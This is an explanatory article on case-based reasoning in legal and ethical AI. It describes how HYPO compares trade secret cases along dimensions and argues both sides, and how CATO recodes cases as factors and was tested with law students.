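# Case-based reasoning systems in law and machine ethics

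## What it means to reason from decided cases

Case-based reasoning settles a new problem by comparing it with earlier problems whose outcomes are known. In law and ethics, the earlier problems are decided cases, each made up of a situation and the verdict that an authority or a group of experts gave on it. Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, must reason this way, and since the early 1980s artificial intelligence researchers have written programs that do a version of it. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley first reported HYPO, a program for trade secret disputes, in 1984. *Case-based reasoning and law* (2006), a survey they wrote with Branting, describes HYPO as the first legal program to use actual precedents. Truth-Teller (1995), SIROCCO (2003) and later GenEth applied the approach to moral dilemmas.

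### Applying a rule, following a case

The philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart gave the famous example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. COHUBICOL's *Examples*, a page from a research project on law and computation, describes a visitor who arrives on a scooter and sees a sign with this rule. He reasons that the ban must be aimed at things that endanger people on foot, such as cars and motorcycles, so he rides in, and a police officer fines him.

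Anyone who applies the rule argues by deduction. Vehicles may not enter, and a scooter is a vehicle, so the scooter may not enter. The argument is valid, but the rule does not establish that a scooter is a vehicle, and that is the only point on which the visitor and the officer disagree.

Suppose now that the scooter is electric, and that a magistrate has already decided two disputes from the same park. She upheld a fine against a courier who had ridden a moped fast among people on foot. She cancelled a fine against a woman in a motorised wheelchair, who had moved at walking pace and had no other way of getting in. The officer can now argue that the scooter has a motor like the moped, and that its rider could have walked, so he should pay as the courier did. This is drawing an analogy, which means arguing that a new case should get the same verdict as an earlier one because it resembles it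 in a relevant respect. The visitor can reply that he rode at walking pace. He is then distinguishing the moped case, which means arguing that a past case should not be followed because it differs from the new one in a relevant respect. He may also draw an analogy with the wheelchair case, and the officer will distinguish that one by pointing out that the woman could not have left her wheelchair at the gate.

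Whether two things are alike depends on the issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons and teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. The reason for the earlier verdict matters just as much. If a magistrate fined a courier for the noise of his moped's engine, a silent scooter would hardly count as similar to the moped, however many parts the two share.

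Distinguishing also has limits. A common-law court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it, and either way it must treat the precedent as correctly decided. A difference therefore counts only if it gives a reason against the earlier verdict that was absent from the earlier case. The visitor cannot escape the fine by pointing out that his scooter is green, because colour is no reason to cancel a fine. A magistrate who let him off for it would in effect be holding that the courier should have been let off too. Analogies are less binding than precedents, since they can be close or remote and a court may find that other reasons outweigh them.

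Several legal theorists hold that precedents lay down rules. The main difficulty for this view is distinguishing, which allows a later court to depart from the supposed rule on facts that fall squarely within it. A second difficulty is that a statute has an official text, whereas later readers have to construct the ruling of a case from the judgment as a whole. The encyclopedia's example is a person who fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail inside. The court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. The case could be about ginger beer, drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The facts fit all four descriptions, and only the court's reasoning favours one over another.

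A court may have to follow an earlier decision that it considers mistaken, unless it has the power to overrule it, whereas a private person who comes to doubt an old decision can reconsider it. A program for legal argument can rely on the authority of the courts whose cases it stores, but no courts decided the cases in an ethics program, so their standing depends on the people who judged them.

### Open texture, and why programmers turned to cases

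"Vehicle" is an open-textured term, meaning that its definition does not settle how it applies to new facts. Hart described such terms as having "a core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases" (quoted in Bench-Capon and Visser, *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*). A car is in the core, and an electric scooter is in the penumbra. Hart concluded that deduction alone is not enough to apply a rule to cases in the penumbra.

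In the 1980s, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules from which a computer could derive whether someone was a citizen. Their program is the classic example of rule-based reasoning, in which a conclusion follows from general conditions once the facts of a case satisfy them. The Act also contains vague conditions, such as "good character". According to COHUBICOL's description of the work, the user typed in whether the applicant was of good character, and the program derived the consequences. Bench-Capon and Visser observe that programs of this type treat a condition like "aged over 65" the same way as a condition like having good cause for a late claim. The user answers both, and so has to resolve the hard legal question before the program applies its rules.

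The approach still had successes. Rissland, Ashley and Loui recount in *AI and Law* that by the mid-1990s government agencies in the Netherlands and Australia were running systems that grew out of it, and that a logical model could expose conflicts and ambiguities in a statute while officials were still drafting it. But the approach did not deal with the penumbra, and some builders confined their programs to easy cases. Bench-Capon and Visser find this unsatisfying because easy cases are difficult to separate from hard ones, and because so much of legal reasoning consists of resolving the hard ones.

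Anne Gardner's 1984 Stanford dissertation examined what happens "when the rules run out", that is, when a rule contains a term that no further rule defines. Her program analysed exam questions about offer and acceptance in contract law, and at such points it turned to examples, which were typical fact patterns rather than real precedents. Real precedents can be used in a similar way. Courts settle the meaning of open-textured terms one dispute at a time, so a programmer can store past disputes and infer the answer to a new one from the answers to the old. Rules and cases can also be combined, as they were in CABARET, a program that Rissland and David Skalak built for tax deductions on home offices. When a taxpayer met every condition of a rule but one, the program looked for cases to argue that he had met the last condition or that it was not really necessary.

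### Casuistry and Strong's five steps

Moral philosophy has its own tradition of reasoning from cases, called casuistry. A casuist compares a hard case with paradigm cases, whose verdicts everyone concerned regards as settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives the example of whether a surrogacy contract is more like an agreement with a babysitter, which is clearly acceptable, or one with a prostitute, which is not clearly acceptable. The Catholic casuists of the Middle Ages described an action by answering a standard set of questions: who did it, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. They believed that complete answers would contain every feature that could matter morally.

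Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry in a 1988 book. They suggested that people in a society deeply divided over moral theory may have to rely more on the cases they agree about than the classic casuists did. The encyclopedia's entry accepts this but adds that modern casuists will reach more tentative and controversial results, because they have less consensus about their paradigms than Renaissance Catholics and Talmudic scholars had. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, gives another reason to work from cases, since a reader who would not listen to an argument framed in a rival theory may still listen to one about a case. He also complains that most ethicists who work this way say little about their method.

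The medical ethicist Carson Strong did say something about it, in 1988. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, held up his procedure as a model that would be worth realising on a computer. Its five steps are these:

1. Identify the middle-level principles and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation. (A middle-level principle is more specific than a theory such as utilitarianism and more general than a verdict.)
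2. Identify the courses of action that are open.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ from one another. Looking at other such cases helps.
4. For each course of action, find a paradigm case, real or hypothetical, in which that course would be justifiable, and name the middle-level principle that would justify it there.
5. Compare the problem with the paradigms and decide which of them it most resembles in its morally relevant factors.

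A legislator, for example, might have to decide whether the state should enforce surrogacy contracts. Her principles might be freedom of contract and the protection of people from having to sell the intimate use of their bodies. Her options are to enforce the contracts or refuse to. Cases of this type differ in whether the money buys care for a child and whether it buys the use of someone's body. She takes the babysitter's contract as her paradigm for enforcing and the prostitute's as her paradigm for refusing. Her decision then depends on the fifth step, but the procedure gives her no way to measure which paradigm is closer. Truth-Teller does not carry out the whole procedure. McLaren and Ashley claim only that it makes the kind of comparison between two cases that the fifth step would need.

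### Agreement without a theory

Jonsen and Toulmin's suggestion presupposes that people can share verdicts without sharing a theory. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people agree on a result, and usually on a modest reason for it, but disagree or have no settled view about the general theory that would justify it. One person wants the law to protect endangered species because she believes in obligations to nature, another because species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure species may yield a medicine, and all three vote for the same statute. Sunstein also applies the term to agreement on a principle but not on its applications, as when people who all condemn murder disagree about abortion. Case-based systems depend on the first kind of agreement,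 which concerns particular outcomes.

### The parts of a case-based system

Every program of this kind needs a representation, the format in which it records a case, and a case base, the set of decided cases it reasons from. Retrieval selects the cases that may bear on a new one, and comparison identifies how the new case resembles and differs from them. Depending on the program, the output can be a verdict, an argument or a list of relevant principles.

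In the simplest design that Bench-Capon and Visser describe, a case is a list of features, one of which is the outcome, and the program copies the outcome of the best match. The park disputes would look like this:

| Case | Motor | Speed | Rider could have walked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moped | yes | fast | yes | fine stands |
| Wheelchair | yes | walking pace | no | fine cancelled |
| Scooter | yes | walking pace | yes | ? |

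Counting shared features produces a tie, since the scooter has two in common with the moped and two with the wheelchair. A designer can break the tie by giving the features weights, and the program will run equally well whichever feature weighs more. If speed weighs more than the ability to walk, the visitor doesn't have to pay, and if it weighs less, he does.

### The argument behind the systems

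The United States Sentencing Commission once tried something close to this without a computer. When its seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes, some people urged them to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set sentences by their power to deter, but nobody had the evidence to do this in detail. According to Stephen Breyer's account, which Sunstein retells, the commission compromised by basing its guidelines primarily on the sentences judges had typically imposed in the past. It drew norms from decided cases without adopting a theory of punishment. Sunstein does not conclude from this that the norms were good, since the old sentences may have reflected ignorance, confusion or prejudice.

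The general form of the idea is an argument with four premises:

1. Competent judges agree on the verdict in many cases.
2. People can record what mattered in each case in a form that other cases share.
3. The recorded cases settle which likenesses count in a new case.
4. The recorded cases reach enough of the new cases that arise.

If all four hold, decided cases can supply norms to people who have no theory in common.

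The first premise requires agreement on verdicts but not on reasons. The second requires a shared vocabulary. "Walking pace" has to mean the same for a wheelchair as for a scooter, and someone has to choose the level of description, as with the snail in the ginger beer. The third matters, as the tie in the table shows, because if the weights come from the designer rather than the cases, the designer has supplied part of the norm. A feature that makes a difference between one pair of cases also need not make the same difference, or any, between another pair, a complication that the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed to in 1988 and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on moral reasoning. The fourth premise concerns coverage. Past cases about a moped and a wheelchair give a magistrate some guidance on a scooter, but much less on a delivery drone that lands on the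 grass.

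## HYPO: arguing both sides of a dispute from past cases

In the park disputes, the electric scooter matched the moped and the wheelchair equally well until a designer decided which feature counted more. Rissland and Ashley built HYPO so that nobody would have to make that decision in advance. A user describes a trade secret dispute, and the program finds the past cases that help each side and prints the arguments each could make from them, but it does not decide the dispute.

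In American law, a company that sues over a trade secret must show that the information was valuable and that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It must also show that the defendant misappropriated the secret, either by using information it knew to be confidential or by obtaining it through means such as bribery or deception. Defendants typically reply that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed the product independently. "Reasonable" and "secret" are open-textured terms, so lawyers use earlier decisions to argue about what they mean.

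### Dimensions

Two cases can be legally similar even when their facts look very different. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy* (2017), describes a line of decisions in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. All of them were dangerous without looking dangerous. A program that matched raw facts would miss this similarity.

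HYPO therefore compares cases along dimensions. A dimension is a scale along which a case can be stronger or weaker for one side. Rissland and Ashley, in *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (1986), gave each one these main parts:

- The prerequisites are the facts that must hold before the dimension applies to a case at all.
- The focal slot is the particular fact that places a case on the scale.
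- The range is the set of values that the focal slot can take.
- The direction states which way the value has to move to strengthen the plaintiff.

Each dimension also carries a list of the stored cases to which it applies. Four of them look like this:

| Dimension | Prerequisites, besides competing companies and the defendant's access to the information | Focal slot and range | Plaintiff is stronger with | Stored cases |
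|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets voluntarily disclosed | The plaintiff told some outsiders | Number of outsiders told, from 0 up | Fewer outsiders | Midland-Ross (100 told, defendant won); Data General (6,000 told, plaintiff won) |
| Disclosures subject to restriction | The plaintiff told some outsiders, and there are non-disclosure agreements | Share of those outsiders bound to secrecy, 0 to 100% | A larger share | Data General (all bound, plaintiff won) |
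| Competitive advantage gained | The defendant saved some expense | Development expense saved, 0 to 100% | A larger saving | Telex v. IBM (plaintiff won) |
| Vertical knowledge | The information has a known subject | Technical, or "vertical", meaning about customers' business operations | Technical information | Automated Systems (vertical, defendant won) |

If a case meets only some of a dimension's prerequisites, the dimension is a near miss. For example, the first dimension in the table is a near miss for a plaintiff who told nobody. The program records near misses because they show which additional fact would change the argument.

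In 1986, Rissland and Ashley's HYPO had about a dozen cases and about thirty dimensions. The version from Ashley's doctoral work had 33 cases and 13 dimensions, by Bench-Capon's count. *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?* (Bench-Capon, 2023) classes ten of the 13 as yes-or-no facts rather than full scales. Another grades a company's security measures in eight steps, from minimal measures to non-disclosure agreements with employees. Some dimensions can help only one side. If the defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change sides, that strongly supports the plaintiff, but not paying anyone doesn't help the defendant.

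### From the facts to the closest cases

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) demonstrates HYPO on Crown Industries v. Kawneer, a real case from 1971. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and had sold and installed it in five shops. It had also disclosed details to a third party, and a Crown employee had disclosed some to Kawneer. Kawneer spent six years developing a competing power pack, and Crown complained that Kawneer had used Crown's trade secrets to do it.

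HYPO first checks the facts against the prerequisites of every dimension. In Crown's dispute, only one dimension applied, the disclosure of secrets to outsiders. The restriction on disclosures was a near miss because none of the outsiders had agreed to keep the secret. Competitive advantage and vertical knowledge were also near misses.

The program then retrieves every stored case that shares at least one dimension with the new dispute, near misses included, and orders these cases by how "on point" they are. Case a is more on point than case b when a shares with the new dispute every dimension that b shares with it, and at least one more.

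One stored case ranks above another only if the dimensions it shares with the current dispute include all those the other shares. Bench-Capon gives the example of another dispute, USM v. Marson, with which the stored case Space Aero shared three dimensions and Automated Systems only two. Space Aero still did not rank higher, because its three did not include both of the dimensions Automated Systems shared. The order is therefore partial, and many pairs of cases are unranked. In the park disputes, the moped and the wheelchair are unranked because each shares with the scooter something the other does not, so each supports an argument for one side.

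Ashley and Rissland call the diagram a claim lattice. The new dispute is at the top, the closest cases are just below it, and each branch represents a different way of arguing. From the lattice HYPO selects each side's most on-point cases, leaving out any whose place depends on a near miss. For Kawneer it found two, Midland-Ross and Yokana. In both, the plaintiff had told outsiders its secrets and lost. For Crown it found none. Its best alternative was Data General, which would be a very close case if the outsiders had promised secrecy. The case base also included the decision in Crown's own case, which ranked as most on point, but there was no point in citing it in the same dispute.

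### Three plies

HYPO arranges its output as a three-ply argument, which consists of a point for one side, the other side's response and a rebuttal. Slightly paraphrased, the argument about Crown runs as follows:

1. **Point for Kawneer.** Kawneer should win, because the defendants in Midland-Ross and Yokana won where the plaintiffs had disclosed their secrets to outsiders.
2. **Response for Crown.** Midland-Ross is different, because the plaintiff there told 100 outsiders and Crown told only seven. In Data General the plaintiff won even though it had told 6,000.
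3. **Rebuttal for Kawneer.** Data General is different, because the outsiders there had agreed to keep the secrets and the outsiders here had not.

(Ashley and Rissland put Crown's outsiders at seven in the printed argument and at five in their discussion of it. The argument works with either number.)

The response distinguishes Midland-Ross by comparing the two cases' positions on a dimension they share. The rebuttal distinguishes Data General by a dimension that applies to only one of the cases. HYPO can also answer a cited case with an opposing one that is more on point. For each of these moves, HYPO needs the direction of the dimension, because a difference helps only the side it favours. If Crown had told 200 people, the difference from the losing plaintiff's 100 would have made Crown's position the weaker one.

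The response also uses Data General to show that disclosing a secret to a great many people does not necessarily defeat a claim, which suggests that some other dimension decided the matter. The rebuttal then identifies that dimension. However, the response does not address Yokana, and a careful lawyer for Crown would have to answer it.

In the actual case, Crown lost, and the court cited Midland-Ross, the case HYPO had picked for Kawneer. Ashley and Rissland count this as agreement between program and court, but the two agreed on the choice of case and differed somewhat in their reasons. The court held that selling the power packs publicly disclosed the secret, even if an engineer would have had to take one apart to find it. On that view, it matters little whether the plaintiff told seven people or a hundred, and Crown's best point in the second ply would not have answered the court's reasoning.

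### Why HYPO names no winner

HYPO stops after the third ply. It can roughly compare the strength of the two positions by looking at each side's most on-point cases. Kawneer had two and Crown had none, which indicates a strong argument for Kawneer. But the program has no step that turns this comparison into a verdict.

HYPO argues both sides by design. Ashley and Rissland held that in reasoning from cases "there seldom is one right answer", and that a program should therefore present its recommendations as alternatives. In his dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument*, Ashley (1988) went further and wrote that in law there are "no right answers", only arguments that set one reading of the cases and facts against another. Ashley had practised law on Wall Street before he turned to computer science, and HYPO works out what the other side will argue, which a lawyer needs to know when preparing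 for trial. It also slants its description of a stored case according to which side is using it, as Ashley (1989) showed in *Defining Salience in Case-Based Arguments*.

A client wants to know how a court is likely to rule, but to decide Data General, a program would need one weight for the 6,000 disclosures, which count against the plaintiff, and another for the 6,000 promises of secrecy, which count for it. *Waiting on Weighting* (Ashley and Rissland, 1988) describes a policy of putting off any assignment of weights for as long as possible and comparing competing considerations without numbers.

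The program also could not have estimated the weights from its cases. Each case typically uses no more than four or five of the 13 dimensions. Bench-Capon points out that fitting a line to separate plaintiffs' wins from defendants' wins would take hundreds or even thousands of cases, far more than a doctoral student in the 1980s could analyse by hand. He adds that people do not reason with cases by fitting lines, so a program that did would have been a poor model of legal argument even if it had predicted well.

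HYPO is also hard to test because it gives no verdict that could be scored as right or wrong. Ashley compared its points and responses with the courts' opinions in four disputes, including Crown's, and its lists of citations with the notes in a legal treatise. He concluded that HYPO compares favourably with judges and attorneys. Four disputes are a small sample, and the comparison covers which cases and points come up, not whether a lawyer who used the program would argue better.

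### Who chose the dimensions

HYPO contains no account of why the law protects trade secrets, so lawyers can use the same printout whether they think the point is to reward invention or to punish dishonesty. In that sense, decided cases organise the dispute without a theory. The court in each case reached its verdict because of some facts and in spite of others, and a later litigant with a similar combination can ask for the same result. In Data General, for example, the plaintiff won because the outsiders who received its secret had promised to keep it, even though there were 6,000 of them.

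However, Rissland and Ashley chose the dimensions themselves, taking them from law journal articles on the state of trade secret law. They counted a fact as relevant if a court had decided a trade secret claim and expressly noted the fact in its opinion. So the choice was far from arbitrary, but the program could not have made it from its own case base.

In the first row of the table, the plaintiff who told 100 outsiders lost, and the plaintiff who told 6,000 won. Someone with only these two results would conclude that spreading a secret widely helps a company protect it. HYPO avoids this conclusion because its developers had already set the direction of the dimension so that fewer disclosures favor the plaintiff, and had added a second dimension to explain why the plaintiff in Data General won anyway. They were surely right about trade secrets, but it was their knowledge of the law that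 made the two cases consistent, and a different pair of dimensions would have given the same verdicts a different meaning.

HYPO leaves out of the argument any fact that fits none of its dimensions. According to the description of Crown's dispute, its power pack had no unique features that the trade did not already know. This seems to help Kawneer, whose lawyers could say that there was no secret to steal, but HYPO had no dimension for uniqueness, so the fact appears in none of the three plies. This is a serious limit on the idea that recorded cases determine which similarities count, because HYPO's cases determine only how particular conflicts between considerations were resolved, and its library of dimensions determines what counts as a consideration. Sunstein later objected that a program of this kind cannot judge for itself which similarities matter.

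### Hypotheticals

The name HYPO comes from "hypos", the lawyers' word for made-up cases. Rissland and Ashley modelled the program's use of hypos on the way Justices of the United States Supreme Court question lawyers. In Sony v. Universal City Studios (1984), a lawyer argued that Sony was liable for selling video recorders if it knew that buyers would use them to copy copyrighted programmes. A Justice asked whether it would matter if the owners of 10 per cent of programmes, and then 50 per cent, did not object to copying. The lawyer answered that a single copyrighted programme was enough. The Justice then asked whether Xerox would be liable if it knew that people were making illegal copies on its machines. "To be consistent, Your Honor, I'd have to say yes," replied the lawyer, who went on to lose the case.

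HYPO makes up its cases by changing the facts of a dispute along its dimensions. Rissland and Ashley illustrate this with an invented lawsuit, Widget-King v. Cupcake, in which Cupcake gained access to Widget-King's confidential information and saved money on a competing product. Widget-King has told no outsiders, so disclosure is a near miss. The program has five methods for changing the facts:

- It can supply the missing fact for a near miss, for instance by having Widget-King tell five outsiders.
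- It can make the case weaker or stronger along a dimension that applies. Raising the number to 150 takes Widget-King past the 100 outsiders that went with defeat in Midland-Ross.
- It can bring in a related dimension that pulls the other way, by having all 150 sign non-disclosure agreements as in Data General.
- It can go to an extreme, either the highest value in the case base (6,000) or the highest the program allows (10 million).
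- It can move the dispute towards a decided case that came out the other way, for instance by making the information vertical as in Automated Systems.

No stored case settles whether something can still be a secret when 10 million people know it and every one of them has promised to keep quiet. Rissland and Ashley remark that this was a practical question once companies were selling software to a mass market. The program cannot answer the question, but it reaches it mechanically, because it has a record that the two dimensions conflict and can push one of them to its limit.

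Hypotheticals can fill gaps between the few stored cases, such as the gap between Crown, with seven outsiders, and Midland-Ross, with 100, where there may be no decided case. They can also show a lawyer which facts are worth looking for. Ashley and Rissland had HYPO rerun Crown's dispute as if the outsiders had agreed to keep the secret. Data General then became the most on-point case because it shared two dimensions with the dispute, while Midland-Ross and Yokana shared one each. This shifted the balance heavily towards Crown, so Crown's lawyer would want to find out whether the outsiders had signed any such agreement.

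A made-up case sometimes suggests a new argument. An early version of HYPO began with a plaintiff who had a very strong case, whose secret was unique technical knowledge about computer hardware, and accidentally changed the secret to knowledge about bank accounting. That is vertical information, so under Automated Systems the change should have weakened the plaintiff's case. The attorney using the program immediately saw that he could distinguish Automated Systems, because the information there had not been unique or given anyone a large advantage. This gave him the beginnings of an argument that the law should protect some vertical knowledge.

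No court has decided a hypothetical, so a judge can dismiss it more easily than a precedent. It has force only if the listener accepts the answer that the arguer expects. Bench-Capon gives an example from the eight-step scale of security measures, on which keeping out some employees is stricter than keeping out visitors. Suppose the plaintiff restricted only visitors. The defendant can argue that even restricting employees would have been inadequate, and a judge who agrees must find the plaintiff's weaker measure inadequate too. But the judge may well disagree, and then the defendant has gained nothing.

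Rissland's next two systems at the University of Massachusetts kept HYPO's dimensions but made less use of hypotheticals. In CABARET, which dealt with tax deductions for home offices, the statute's rules narrowed a dispute to a single contested term. The program then compared cases only on points that bore on that term, which spared the user many irrelevant distinctions, and it invented a case only when no real one fit the argument. BankXX, which Rissland built with Skalak and Timur Friedman for personal bankruptcy law, searched a network of cases, citations, legal theories and typical debtor stories for material to use in an argument. At each step it estimated how much another item would add. Rissland and colleagues explain that once it had plenty of on-point cases for one side, another such case would add little, so the search moved on to other material. Bench-Capon considers BankXX unduly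 neglected and could find no obvious descendants.

By 2023 he could report little or no work on hypotheticals in the field since about 2010. He attributes the decline partly to a change in what researchers wanted to model. Judges use hypotheticals while they are still working out which test to apply, mostly in oral argument. Their written opinions then state the test and apply it. Researchers increasingly built programs to justify outcomes, as opinions do, and these programs had no step for considering hypotheticals.

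The other cause was a change in how programs recorded cases. CATO, HYPO's best-known successor, replaced dimensions with factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. Somebody who records the factor "secrets disclosed to outsiders" for Crown has already decided that seven outsiders are enough to count against it, so the program has no number to vary.

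## CATO: simplifying cases to factors and predicting outcomes

Beginning law students can usually find differences between two cases, but many cannot tell which ones help their client. Desai and Ashley (2002) note in *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* that some students cite differences that damage their own side. After moving to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989, Ashley built CATO with his doctoral student Vincent Aleven to teach students how to distinguish cases. Like HYPO, the program covers trade secrets. It was meant to teach students which differences they could use against a cited case and how an opponent could downplay those differences.

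### Factors in place of dimensions

CATO records a case as a list of the factors present in it, each of them a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side, and 148 cases, where HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases. Bench-Capon worked out how the two vocabularies correspond, and these are some of his matches:

| HYPO's dimension | CATO's factors |
|---|---|
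| Number of outsiders told | "Secrets disclosed to outsiders", for any number above zero (favours defendant); "disclosure in a public forum", for a point far along the scale (favours defendant) |
| Security measures, in eight steps | "No security measures", for the lowest step (favours defendant); "security measures", for all the others (favours plaintiff) |
| Share of outsiders bound to secrecy | "Outsider disclosures restricted" (favours plaintiff) |

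Twelve of the factors have no counterpart in HYPO. Most of them concern how the defendant got the information, such as by deception or by reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). Two others are "unique product" and "information known to competitors". With these, CATO could record that the trade already knew all the features of Crown's power pack, a fact HYPO left out.

But CATO could not make HYPO's main argument for Crown, which was that Crown had told far fewer outsiders than the plaintiff in Midland-Ross. In CATO, both cases would contain the factor for disclosure to outsiders, so CATO would have no difference to cite. It could still make HYPO's answer to Data General, because the outsiders' promise of secrecy is a separate factor. Bench-Capon considers the loss of magnitude harmless for CATO's purpose, since the students were learning to compare cases, not to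 decide which factors a case contains.

In return, comparing two cases becomes a matter of comparing two lists. Desai and Ashley describe the dispute over Lynchburg Lemonade, a cocktail that Tony Mason invented and that only his tavern sold. Mason took some steps to protect the recipe, but he disclosed it to a sales agent of the Jack Daniel's distillery during negotiations. The agent knew that it was a secret formula. The distillery then marketed the same kind of cocktail without paying Mason, although it could also have worked out the recipe from the drink itself. Mason's lawyer might cite Bryce v. Gladstone, which the plaintiff won. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, list the factors in the two cases as follows:

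| Factor | Favours | Mason | Bryce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in negotiations | Defendant | yes | yes |
| Security measures | Plaintiff | yes | yes |
| Defendant knew information was confidential | Plaintiff | yes | yes |
| Unique product | Plaintiff | yes | no |
| Information could be reverse-engineered | Defendant | yes | no |
| Defendant agreed not to disclose | Plaintiff | no | yes |
| Identical products | Plaintiff | no | yes |

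Mason can base his analogy on the shared factors. A difference counts as a distinction only if it makes Mason's case weaker than that of the plaintiff in Bryce, so the distillery can use the last three rows of the table. It cannot use the uniqueness of Mason's product, because the plaintiff in Bryce won without that strength.

Desai and Ashley, however, also record the identical-products factor in Mason's dispute, since the distillery was selling the same kind of drink. Under their coding, the two cases share this factor, so the distillery has one fewer argument. CATO cannot determine which coding is right, because only the person who enters the case looks at the facts.

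### What the students knew and the program did not

An early version of CATO had 45 cases and no record of why any factor matters. *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) describes a trial of this version with first-semester law students. Seven students worked with the program in pairs for two two-hour sessions, while Ashley guided them and Aleven typed in their queries. Ten others spent the same time in a classroom with legal methods instructors, working on the same two problems and searching for cases in Westlaw, a commercial database of court opinions.

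On the final argument questions, the CATO group averaged 41 per cent of the maximum score and the classroom group 46, a difference that was not statistically significant. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and Ashley's presence makes it hard to say what the program contributed. Without knowing their source, the graders also marked some answers that CATO had generated and gave them 78 per cent, more than any student got. Aleven and Ashley concede that the program's answers may have scored well because they were better organised, or just because they were printed.

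The students nevertheless made arguments that CATO could not. In one exercise they had to defend a company against Motorola by citing Eaton, a similar case that the defendant had won. According to CATO, Motorola could distinguish Eaton because the information in Eaton could be reverse-engineered and because the defendant in Motorola's case had bribed employees to switch employers. The students replied that reverse engineering hardly matters when competitors already know the information, as they did in both cases. That reply depends on knowing what the factors mean. The students also went back to the written summary of the facts and argued that the "bribe" was only the salary and bonus any company might offer to attract skilled workers, which called into question whether the bribery factor should be on the list at all.

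Another student reasoned from his understanding of what secrecy is for that security measures are pointless once a secret is out. He concluded that defendants should win every case in which the plaintiff had protected the information but outsiders or competitors knew it. He searched CATO's cases for this combination and was surprised to find that some plaintiffs had won. He then refined his theory by looking at the other factors in one of those cases.

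### The factor hierarchy

By 1997 CATO contained some of this missing knowledge in five factor hierarchies, which link the factors to more abstract legal concerns that Aleven and Ashley called abstract factors. The abstract factor "questionable means", for example, is supported if the defendant used deception and weakened if the defendant reverse-engineered the product. Each hierarchy has a legal issue at the top: whether the information was valuable, whether the plaintiff kept it secret, whether the defendant used improper means, whether the parties had a confidential relationship, and whether the defendant used the information. Aleven and Ashley (1997), in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, also divide the links into strong and weak ones.

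The hierarchy lets the two sides argue about how much a distinction matters. Suppose the distillery points out that the defendant in Bryce had agreed not to disclose the information, while it had made no such agreement with Mason. Mason's lawyer can downplay this because, in the hierarchy as Wyner and colleagues present it, a non-disclosure agreement and security measures fall under the same abstract factor, which concerns the plaintiff's efforts at secrecy. He can say that both plaintiffs tried to keep their secrets and that how they did it is unimportant.

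The distillery can emphasise the same distinction by describing it less abstractly. Wyner and colleagues leave out some of CATO's intermediate layers, including an abstract factor that Bench-Capon mentions for an express confidentiality agreement. The agreement in Bryce supports this factor, but nothing in Mason's dispute does. The distillery can therefore say that it promised Mason nothing, whereas the defendant in Bryce broke an explicit promise.

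Bench-Capon explains the choice between downplaying and emphasising a distinction in terms of family relations. If the new case contains a sibling of the missing factor, under the same abstract factor, the arguer can downplay the distinction. If it has nothing closer than a cousin, the opponent can emphasise it. But whether a non-disclosure agreement and security measures are siblings or cousins depends on how many layers of the hierarchy the arguer takes into account. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) describes algorithms that choose, for each pair of cases, how abstractly to characterise a difference, and that block an interpretation if other factors strongly contradict it. Deciding how broadly to read the ginger beer case involves a similar choice.

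Factors can also cancel each other out. The distillery's point about reverse engineering falls under the same abstract factor as Mason's unique product but favours the opposite side, so Mason's lawyer can argue that they balance. This reply is weaker because a cocktail can be unique and still be easy for any bartender to work out, and the hierarchy doesn't measure how much each factor weighs. In Wyner and colleagues' coding, Mason has nothing to substitute for the identical products in Bryce or to cancel them, so the distillery can press that point too.

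The hierarchy is a modest theory of trade secret law that Aleven and Ashley wrote by hand. They do not explain in their 1997 account how they arrived at it. Grouping the factors differently would produce different siblings from the same 148 cases, and some distinctions that a lawyer can now downplay would become serious.

CATO's full repertoire consists of eight argument moves:

- drawing an analogy to a past case with a favourable outcome
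- distinguishing a past case with an unfavourable outcome
- downplaying a distinction
- emphasising a distinction
- citing a favourable case to stress the strengths of one's own
- citing a favourable case to argue that a weakness is not fatal
- answering a cited case with a counterexample that is more on point
- answering a cited case with a counterexample that is equally on point

Downplaying and emphasising are new in CATO, because they need the hierarchy. The others build on what HYPO did.

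### CATO against a human teacher

Aleven and Ashley tested the finished program for three weeks in a first-year legal writing course at Pittsburgh. One group of students used CATO, which generated example arguments on request, while a control group learned the same skills in small groups from a highly experienced instructor. Both groups improved by about the same amount on a test of basic argument skills, such as distinguishing a case. A program that can do as well as a good teacher with a small class is useful to law schools, which can rarely afford much small-group teaching.

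The students then had to write an advanced legal memo, and the CATO group did worse. A memo writer has to choose from many possible points, put them in order and relate them to the facts. In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven attributes the result to how the program broke argument down into separate skills, and concludes that students should practise with complex problems from the start.

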